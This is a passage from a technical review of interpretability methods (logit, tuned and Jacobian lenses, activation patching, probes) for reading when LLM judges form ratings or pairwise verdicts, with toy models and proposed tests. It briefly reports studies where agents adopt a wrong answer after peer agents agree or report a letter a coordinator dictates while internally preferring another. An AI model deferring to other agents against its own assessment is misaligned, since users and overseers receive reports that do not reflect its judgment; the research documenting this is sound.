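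Even when the readings made sense, they favored some tokens over others. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, for both the lens and the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A difference of 4 bits would arise if the lens assigned every token the model predicts a sixteenth of the probability the model gives it, and assigned the rest to tokens the model never predicts. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the 75 times larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

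Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the sequence of readings as a model updating its beliefs, because one can't predict which way rational beliefs will change. If the lens gives "5" too much probability at layer 20 for every summary, we know before seeing a summary that the probability of "5" will fall by the last layer. The early "5" in Prometheus may come from such a bias, in which case we can't learn anything about the judge from it.

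The lens can misread earlier layers partly because hidden states change form with depth. In Pythia 12B, two entries of the hidden state become far more variable than the rest at layer 4 and dominate comparisons between layers. Even without those two, the way the entries vary together differs more the further apart two layers are, often with a sharp change at the last layer. The size of the problem also varies by model. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on GPT-Neo, so researchers have to measure the bias on each judge.

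### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, gives each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U)$$

The matrix can undo a rotation or a change of scale, and the vector can remove a constant offset. In the toy model, the matrix would turn (3, −1) back into (1, 3), and adding the vector (−3, 0) would turn (4, 3) back into (1, 3).

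The judge itself stays unchanged. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output $p_L$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over many positions in ordinary text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_v p_L(v) \log \frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the lens's reading gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the model's own distribution. Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. For a 32-layer judge with 4,096-entry states, the tuned lens's corrections contain roughly 540 million numbers. The tuned lens had much less bias than the plain lens and predicted the next token better in all the model families they tested.

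But a correction trained to predict the final answer may add a step the model has not yet computed. Suppose the state at layer 8 records only that the summary contains a misspelling, and later layers turn this into a "3". If most misspelled summaries end up with a 3, the correction can learn to map the misspelling directly to "3". The reading would then show a rating at layer 8 that the judge had not yet computed.

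The vector can produce a rating without any information about the text. If a state contains nothing that helps predict the output, the loss is lowest when the reading equals the average output. A tuned lens trained on a judge's own prompts would learn, even for the first layer, that the answer is a digit and usually, for example, a 3. The rating-token mass would be close to 1 at every layer, and every summary with a final rating of 3 would seem to have had that rating from the first layer. Training on ordinary text largely avoids this, but the correction may then fit the rating position poorly.

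In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found both problems in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer "red" to one of their prompts, the model first had to work out "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward and never ranked "Mars" first. The plain lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix changed almost nothing. Its better predictions there came from the vector alone, so the correction was the same for every text.

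They also observed that the tuned lens can detect early what kind of token the answer will be, and then show the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues, who used a tuned lens to study how models choose among fixed answers, found valid answers near the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers. Their patching experiment does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence than the lens result that models determine the kind of answer before the specific answer.

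For some purposes, the choice between the two lenses hardly matters. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the lenses agree on easy pairwise judging items. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to predict from lens readings whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. For three Llama models, the accuracy was 77.6 to 78.2% with the plain lens and 77.5 to 77.9% with the tuned lens. However, each classifier received the readings from all layers and could learn to compensate for a biased one, so the two lenses may still differ on the layer at which an answer appears.

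Vasava and Jiang chose the plain lens because a tuned lens needs separate training for every layer, which makes its readings hard to compare across model families. This concern is reasonable because the steepest rise comes at layer 26 in one judge and layer 25 in the other, and the training of a lens could produce a one-layer difference. But even with the same formula, the plain lens may be more accurate on one judge than the other, because hidden states may change form more in a Mistral model than in a Llama model.

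The concern is weaker for the comparison between Themis and its base model, Llama-3-8B. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On conversations, the lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself. One tuned lens might therefore work for both Themis and Llama-3-8B. If the rise still came two layers earlier in Themis with that lens, a change in the form of the hidden states would be a less likely explanation.

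### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It corrects an earlier state by using the effect that a small change in that state has on the final state. The matrix of these effects, the Jacobian, follows from the sum that makes up the residual stream. At a single position it is

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

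The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of the state that passes through unchanged, and the second term for the way later layers respond to the state. The logit lens keeps only $I$. Because the model is not linear, the Jacobian differs between prompts and positions, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over the effects on the same position and all later ones. The average, $J_\ell$, multiplies the state before decoding:

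$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

No step in this calculation optimizes for a match with the final answer, so the lens has fewer ways to pick up shortcuts. In the toy model, $J_\ell$ would be the quarter turn back, and the reading would be correct. The Jacobian lens would not correct the constant offset, because subtracting the same vector from every state doesn't change the derivative. It would decode (4, 3) as "2", just like the plain lens.

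Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this step most often on all six. Its lead over the plain lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four, and the tuned lens did worse than both. The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate step from the hidden states, and removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output most. A Jacobian lens computed from as few as 10 texts still beat the other two lenses.

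The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because they built the lens to find what the model might say at any later point. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also warns against treating the lens's probabilities as next-token predictions. So the rating-token mass from a Jacobian lens does not measure how likely the judge is to print a digit next. A high lens score for "4" might come from "4 people" in the article, because the lens also picks up numbers that a model is tracking. When Claude had to count the characters in a 40-character line, the readings included "forty", "39" and "41".

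Gurnee and colleagues tested a variant that uses only the effect on the same position, which would suit a judge that prints a single digit. Their default version stops at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise. A researcher studying Themis or Prometheus should probably include the last layer, since its MLP strongly affects both judges' ratings.

Other studies support the Jacobian lens less clearly. In *Silent Dissent*, agents completed statements such as one about the capital of the country with the Sagrada Familia, then saw other agents agree on a wrong answer. For agents that adopted the wrong answer, the study measured how often the unstated step (Spain in this example) was among the lens's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. This difference was 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24 for three models with the Jacobian lens, and at most 0.06 with the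 plain lens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a relative of Themis, it was only 0.03 with the Jacobian lens.

The gap also depended on the cut-off at 100 tokens. Without it, the plain lens separated the missing step from the control about as well as the Jacobian lens in one of the three models and slightly better in another. So the plain lens may rank the digits sensibly against each other even in layers where none of them is near the top of the vocabulary. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports another comparison, in which the Jacobian lens detected a truth inside a model in 25 of 29 cases and the plain lens in 21. All four disagreements favored the Jacobian lens, but by chance alone all four would favor the same lens one time in eight.

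In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens had its clearest advantage between 38% and 58% of the model's depth. Below that range, all the lenses gave mostly noise, and above it the gap between the plain and Jacobian lenses began to narrow. If the same held for Themis, the advantage would be clearest at about layers 12 to 18. Information about the error reaches the rating position at layers 13 to 15, so a Jacobian lens could show whether that information already favors one digit. The steep rise at layer 26 is in a range where the plain and Jacobian lenses should largely agree.

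### When later layers overwrite a correct reading

An earlier rating can also differ from the final one because later layers changed it. Datta and colleagues argue that later layers change the answer when models count the letters in a word. The models they tested did little better than the 33% expected from guessing among the counts 1, 2 and 3. Yet probes at the last token of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words the model miscounted.

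Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track how much more probable the model's wrong answer was than the correct one. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all the growth in this gap came from the last layer's MLP, which widened it by about 7.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the second-to-last MLP added about 4 points, the last attention block 9 and the last MLP 8. The researchers conclude that late layers suppress the correct answer, and they found the same pattern in larger and instruction-tuned models.

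The lens curves alone don't establish this, because they cover only questions that the model got wrong. The gap in probability between the wrong digit and the correct one starts near zero, when both are improbable, and has to be positive at the end because the model chose the wrong digit. If the correct digit rose from 0 to 0.2 and the wrong one from 0 to 0.7, the gap would grow to 0.5 even though no layer had suppressed anything. The probes show that the information existed, but in Qwen2.5-3B their accuracy was lower at the position where the model predicts its answer, so some of the count may never have reached that position.

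Patching partly supports the claim. The researchers copied the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered prompt. This moved the model away from the first prompt's correct count by 10 to 15% of the difference between the runs.

Suppose the lens shows "2" at layer 24 of a judge and the output is "4". If later layers overwrote the "2", at least one of them must raise "4" relative to "2", and removing its contribution should move the output back toward "2". If the lens misread layer 24, the state there may already have favored "4" in a form the lens can't read, and a better lens should show that.

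The tuned lens is a poor choice for this test because it can hide changes made by later layers. If those layers regularly turn a "2" into a "4", the lens is trained to decode the earlier state as "4". The Jacobian lens has a milder version of this problem, because its average includes the usual response of the later layers. The plain lens leaves those layers out, so it can still show an answer that they later overwrite.

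Overwriting is the more likely explanation for the late fall of the leading rating in Prometheus, because patching the last MLP shows its effect on the actual output without relying on decoding an earlier state.

Mukherjee and Sitaram gave pairwise judges pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The plain lens was wrong at every depth on these pairs, so there was no correct reading for later layers to overwrite. But a trained probe could often identify the better answer from the judges' hidden states, which means they contained useful information that the lens did not decode as the correct label.

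### Checks for a judge

A researcher can measure the lens's constant bias by replacing the article and summary with neutral filler and reading every layer again. Suppose that at layer 20 the filler gives "2" a share of 0.02 and "5" a share of 0.80, while a faulty summary gives them 0.10 and 0.60. The lens still ranks "5" first for the faulty summary, but the text has raised the odds of "2" against "5" almost sevenfold, from 1:40 to 1:6.

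Shuffling the words of the summary gives a harder test, because it keeps the length and vocabulary but destroys the meaning. The final rating should drop. If the reading at layer 20 stays the same, it probably reflects a constant or a surface feature such as length.

Any method with trained parts also needs a control with shuffled labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe reached an accuracy of 0.686 on their hardest pairs after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. A probe trained on randomly reassigned labels reached 0.507, about chance, so the method was not creating the result. For a tuned lens, one could retrain the corrections after assigning each summary's final output to a different summary. Any rating the retrained lens shows comes from the average output.

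A second lens is most useful for comparing the layer at which good and bad summaries separate. If the plain and Jacobian lenses put this at about the same layer, a mismatch between layers is an unlikely explanation. If only the tuned lens separates them earlier, it may have found a rating that the others missed, or it may be predicting the final answer before the judge has formed it. Researchers need patching to tell which. They should fit the second lens on the judge's own weights where possible. For its main results on Gemma, *Silent Dissent* refitted the Jacobian lens because the published one came from the base model.

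Another check is to keep the article and summary but end the prompt with a request that needs no rating, such as naming the language of the summary. The digits should then stay improbable through the last layer. If their shares of the probability at a middle layer still separate good summaries from bad ones, the lens is picking up something that doesn't depend on the model preparing to print a rating, whether an assessment of quality or numbers in the text.

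The judge may still have assessed the summary even if the separation disappears. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude different questions about the same passage. "Adjective" appeared in the Jacobian lens when they asked for the part of speech of the next word, but not when they asked only for the next word, even though Claude correctly continued with an adjective.

One could also test whether the lens can find a rating that the judge doesn't print, by telling the judge to answer "3" whatever it thinks of the summary and looking for the rating it gives under the normal prompt. In a similar test in *Silent Dissent*, a coordinator told an agent which answer letter to report. At a layer chosen in advance, the agent's own preferred letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. If a judge gave the same result, failing to find a rating at an early layer would be very weak evidence that the judge had not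 formed one.

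## Whether the decoded rating is the one the judge acts on

If a lens or a probe finds a "2" in a judge's middle layers and the judge then prints a 2, later layers may have turned the middle state into the printed digit. The two could also match because both depend on something else, such as the length of the text. Mukherjee and Sitaram address this problem, mostly in pairwise judges, by separating three claims that are easy to confuse.

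### Three claims about a hidden state

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed | Claimed by the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The information can be read from the state | A probe or lens that beats a control with shuffled labels | Yes |
| Causal influence | Changing the state changes the verdict | Patching, or adding or removing directions during a run | Yes |
| Causal use | The judge relied on that information for its own verdict | An intervention on that information alone, plus evidence that it drives ordinary verdicts | No |

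Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judge acts on the decoded rating, so the evidence listed for causal use is our suggestion. They also avoid phrases like "the judge knows".

The judge does not necessarily use a quantity just because a probe can decode it from a state and replacing that state changes the verdict. Suppose a state encodes both the quality and the length of two answers, and the judge always picks the longer one. A probe can read quality from this state, and replacing the state with one in which the other answer is longer changes the verdict, even though the judge ignores quality.

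Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). If changing a state makes a model refuse a request, the state affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not show that it is the model's mechanism for refusing.

### Patching changes the verdict before the lens shows it

The study covers 14 published datasets and 64 open-weight models with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Fifty of the models are judges that print a verdict. Nine are reward models, which output a number instead of a token, and five are judges too large for the researchers to edit. The researchers could intervene on 41 of the 50 judges.

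For each of these judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured the causal decision depth as follows:

1. Run the judge on a pair of answers and note its verdict.
2. Run it on the same pair with the answers swapped, and save the hidden state at the final position.
3. Repeat the original run, but replace the state at one depth with the saved one and let the later layers continue.
4. Do this at ten depths for 8 to 12 pairs. The causal decision depth is the shallowest depth at which the verdict changes on more than half of the pairs.

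Swapping the answers changes the correct label, so a judge that picks the same answer in both orders prints "A" in one run and "B" in the other. A successful patch therefore turns the "A" into a "B".

Two judges did not reach a majority at any depth. For the other 39, the median causal decision depth was 0.585, while the lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.906, or roughly layers 19 and 29 in a 32-layer judge. In 34 of the 39 judges, patching changed the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens first matched it.

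Neither depth is precise, because the ten depths are about three layers apart in a 32-layer judge and 8 to 12 pairs are a small sample. A patch that changed 40% of all verdicts would still change most of the verdicts in a sample of eight pairs 17% of the time. Taking the shallowest depth with a majority therefore makes the result somewhat too early. However, the spacing between depths is too small to explain the median difference of about ten layers.

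Swapping the answers can instead make the causal decision depth too late. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders prints "A" twice, so copying even the whole final state leaves the verdict at "A". In *Will the Judge Flip?*, swapping the answers changed which one four judges preferred on 19 to 47 of 100 pairs. For the judge with 47 such pairs, copying the final state could change the label on only 53%. Unless researchers exclude these pairs, the measured depth will tend to be too late for a judge with a strong position bias.

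With only two labels, the lens will often match by chance, so if the researchers took the first match for each pair, we would expect much earlier depths than 0.906. They may have required agreement across many pairs, or compared the label with the entire vocabulary. If they used the entire vocabulary, part of the gap between 0.585 and 0.906 would reflect when the judge becomes ready to output any label, as the rating-token mass does for digits.

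The 50 judges belong to 21 model families, and 11 of the judges come from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Mukherjee and Sitaram account for this when they test how well probes predict human preferences, but they do not publish depths by family. So we can't tell whether the order of the two depths is equally common in all families.

Their steering results support the same conclusion. They added a direction to the judges' hidden state and measured how strongly the verdict responded. The response was 0.13 at 20% of the depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. This gradual increase fits a verdict that forms over many layers better than one that appears at a single layer.

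They also compared direct logit attribution, which measures a component's direct contribution to the label's logit, with the effect of disabling the component. The two rankings of components correlated at only 0.31. Attribution was highest at layer 30, but disabling components had the largest effect at layer 18. They found that 82% of the effect behind biased verdicts was indirect, meaning that it passed through later components. Direct attribution misses these indirect effects, and so does the plain lens, because it skips all the later layers.

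### How a state can determine the verdict without being readable

A toy model shows how both depths can be correct. Its hidden state has three entries. The unembedding reads the logit of "A" from the first entry and the logit of "B" from the second, and it ignores the third. To keep the numbers simple, this model has no final normalisation. The verdict then develops in four steps:

1. By the middle layers, attention has brought in enough information to set the third entry, which is 2 if the first answer is better and −2 if the second is better. The first two entries are both 1.
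2. The lens reads the middle state. The logits of "A" and "B" are equal, so each gets half of the probability regardless of the third entry.
3. A later layer adds the third entry to the first one and subtracts it from the second.
4. The unembedding reads the result, and the better answer's label gets 98% of the probability.

| Run | Middle state | Lens: share of "A" | Final state | Output: share of "A" |
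|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, −2) | 50% | (−1, 3, −2) | 2% |
| Middle state replaced | (1, 1, 2) | 50% | (3, −1, 2) | 98% |

Replacing the middle state changes the verdict from "B" to "A", even though the lens gives the same reading for both states. Removing the later layer would also remove the verdict. So the middle state determines the verdict only in combination with a layer that can translate it.

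Something similar may happen in Olmo 7B Instruct when it answers multiple-choice questions. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between prompts with the correct answer in different positions, layer 24 had the decisive effect. When they kept the position the same but changed the labels from letters to numbers, layer 29 did. One explanation they suggest is that layer 24 encodes the answer's position, such as "the second option", and layer 29 encodes its label. If so, the model would have chosen an option by layer 25 but not yet converted it into a "B" that the lens could show.

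A judge that rates one text could work the same way. A direction for "poor summary" in the middle layers could determine the rating well before any layer translates that direction into a "2".

### Why an early flip need not mean an early decision

Replacing a hidden state copies everything in it, including evidence that the judge has not yet turned into a verdict. Suppose the hidden state at a middle layer holds separate quality scores for the two answers, 5 for the first and 3 for the second, and a later layer compares them. In the run with the answers swapped, the state holds 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Copying that state changes the verdict, even though neither run had compared the answers by that layer. A linear probe wouldn't reveal that the comparison hadn't happened yet, because the probe can subtract one score from the other itself.

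Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that the decision may form gradually, and they describe the depth they report only as the point where patching first shows sufficient information. After the patch, attention at the final position can still draw on the original prompt in every later layer. If the verdict changes anyway, what attention brings in later is not enough to restore the original verdict. So by a little over halfway through the model, the final position usually contains enough information to outweigh whatever arrives afterwards.

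The swap could also miss an early decision. Suppose the judge first represents its preference by content, as "the answer that mentions Paris", and looks up that answer's label later. Both orders would then produce the same preference in the middle layers, and copying it would change nothing. The patch would have an effect only in later layers, where the state encodes a slot or a label. The causal decision depth could therefore be earlier than the actual decision in some judges and later in others.

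The same question is open for Themis and Prometheus. In both, information about an error reaches the rating position early, but that information may already be a rating or may only be evidence for one.

### When the verdict is wrong but the hidden state is informative

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared the judge's hidden states and its verdicts with human preferences, using LLMBar, a benchmark of instructions with two answers each. It has 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones, according to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer departs from the instruction but has superficial strengths, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. People have little trouble with these pairs. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports 95% agreement between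 expert annotators on them.

The 50 judges did worse than chance on it, although their median accuracy on the easy pairs was 0.89.

| Method on the adversarial pairs | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Verdict from one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Average over all layers | 0.461 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the lens readings of all layers | 0.758 |
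| Probe on hidden states | 0.846 |
| Probe on hidden states, surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Same probe with shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Averaging over the two orders made the judges slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards longer answers, which position bias had partly hidden.

Choosing the shorter answer reaches 0.799, so length could account for much of the probe's 0.846. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the linear influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and trained the probe again. It still beat the shuffled control for all 50 judges. On pairs balanced for length, a probe reached 0.684, compared with 0.482 for the verdicts.

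Some of the remaining accuracy could still come from superficial cues. An engaging tone helps make the worse answers appealing, and removing length and formatting may not remove it. The probe was also trained on human labels for the same kind of pairs, so it could have learned to score appealing answers lower even if the judge never did. The states contain information that predicts the human labels beyond the measured features, but this doesn't show that the judge identified the better answer and then chose the other one.

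On these pairs, the untrained logit lens disagreed with people at every depth, and so did most of the final verdicts. The lens may therefore have correctly shown judges that leaned towards the worse answer throughout. On easy items, the logit lens and the tuned lens found the verdict at the same depth.

A wrong reading can still be informative. The probe on the lens readings has only one weight per layer and one constant, yet it reached an accuracy of 0.758 using the same readings that were wrong on their own. It can give a layer a negative weight, or use the difference between a middle layer and the last one. But much of its success came from surface features, since its accuracy fell to 0.610 after the researchers removed them.

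### What a missing rating in the lens can mean

If the lens shows no preference at some layer, the state may contain no information about the verdict, or it may contain information that later layers translate, as in the toy model, or ignore. *Cherry-pick Override* draws a similar conclusion for judges that write out their reasoning first, where a label with almost no probability may still have been a candidate earlier.

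*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching can disagree in both directions. In models that count objects in images, patching the objects' middle-layer states changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those states. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' states, but patching them had no effect.

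We don't know whether the judges' later layers use the information that the probe found on LLMBar. One of Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiments suggests that this information has limited influence. They removed the directions that represent length from the hidden states, which changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. If length had been overriding an otherwise effective assessment of quality, agreement with people should have risen, but it stayed the same. However, removing length doesn't remove tone or formatting, which could still have misled the judges.

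Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested this more directly in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*. They asked five speech models to name the emotion in a voice recording. On average over two datasets, the models answered correctly 47% of the time, while a probe at the same position was correct 75% of the time.

The researchers then split the hidden state into two parts. One part lies along the unembedding directions of the four answers, the only directions the final output depends on directly. In the rest of the state, they found the four directions that best predicted the emotion. They took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions, and copied only one of these parts from one run to the other.

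Copying the part along the answer directions changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than copying random directions. For the emotion directions outside that part, the difference was at most about 2 points. The models therefore contained information about the emotion that rarely affected their answers, at least through these four directions.

The effect also depended on the layer in the one case that Peng and Nuchged followed through the model. Copying the outside directions had almost no effect at layer 16, worked best at layer 20 and became weaker closer to the output, while the effect of the answer directions kept growing towards the output. We would expect this pattern if middle layers can still translate information into an answer, and information that is still untranslated when it reaches the upper layers loses its influence.

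The same split would work for a judge with five rating tokens. If the judge's middle layers hold an assessment that later layers turn into a digit, then copying the part outside the five digits' directions at layer 18 should change the rating. By layer 30, copying the part along those directions should have most of the effect.

### Ratings of a single answer

Pairwise verdicts are often settled at 0.585 of the depth, but the same can't be assumed of a 1 to 5 rating. When judges rated single answers against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth, later than in any other format they tested and later than the steep rise of the digits in Themis and Prometheus, at about 0.8. The difference could come from the models, the prompts, or the measurement. A single answer has no partner to swap with, so measuring its decision depth requires a different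 source for the patch than the procedure for pairs uses.

Reading the internal states brought no advantage on two of the rubric benchmarks. Both are in Indian languages, and each has 80 human scores. The table gives the Spearman correlations with these scores.

| Benchmark | Judges | Printed score | Best earlier layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

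The judges' printed scores were unrelated to the human ones, so these benchmarks can't show what earlier layers add when a judge rates reasonably well, as the judges did in Lai and colleagues' study of LAGER. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted that the earlier layers and the probe would add nothing, but the correlations would look the same if the judges had not understood the texts well enough to assess them at any layer. The 80 texts also provide little data for training a probe, and the sampling error for one judge's correlation is about 0.11.

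### Tests for "the rating forms at layer L"

The following tests would support a claim that a judge's rating forms at a particular layer, such as layer 20. Each test rules out an explanation that the previous ones leave open.

1. **Read the rating.** From layer 20 on, but not before, a lens or probe should separate texts that the judge goes on to rate high from those it rates low. The probe should learn to predict the judge's own ratings, because one trained on human scores may find information the judge never uses. A control with shuffled labels is necessary too.

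2. **Replace the whole state.** Take a summary that gets a 4 and a faulty version that gets a 2, and copy the state at the rating position from one run to the other at every layer. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, copying from the clean run into the faulty one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the rating, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The results can differ. In their example, three components are necessary but only one is sufficient alone. States from real runs are preferable to zeros, which *reward-lens* (2026) warns are unlike anything the model normally produces.

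3. **Replace only the rating.** Find a few directions that predict the judge's rating on other texts, and copy only the values along them. Random directions of the same number serve as a control. If replacing the whole state works from layer 15 but replacing these directions works only from layer 20, the earlier state probably held evidence that the judge had not yet turned into a rating. A failure is harder to interpret. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features most aligned with a probe need not be the ones the model uses, so the researcher may simply have picked the wrong directions.

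4. **Change the meaning of the digits.** Copy the state for an excellent summary into a prompt where 1 is the best rating and 5 the worst. If the judge prints "1", the state held an assessment that later layers translated under the new scale. If it prints "5", the state already held the digit.

5. **Change the criterion.** Take an accurate summary full of misspellings, and copy its state from a prompt about spelling into a prompt about accuracy. A low rating would suggest that the state already held a finished assessment. A high one would suggest that later layers could still assess the summary by the new criterion.

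6. **Remove the rating from ordinary runs.** Set the values along the rating directions to their average over many texts, without copying anything from another run. If the judge relies on these directions, good and bad summaries should now get similar ratings. Doing the same at layer 15 should have little effect, because the layers up to 20 would still write the rating afterwards. This comes closest to testing causal use, and it needs many more than a dozen texts, with several prompts, before the result says much about the judge in general.
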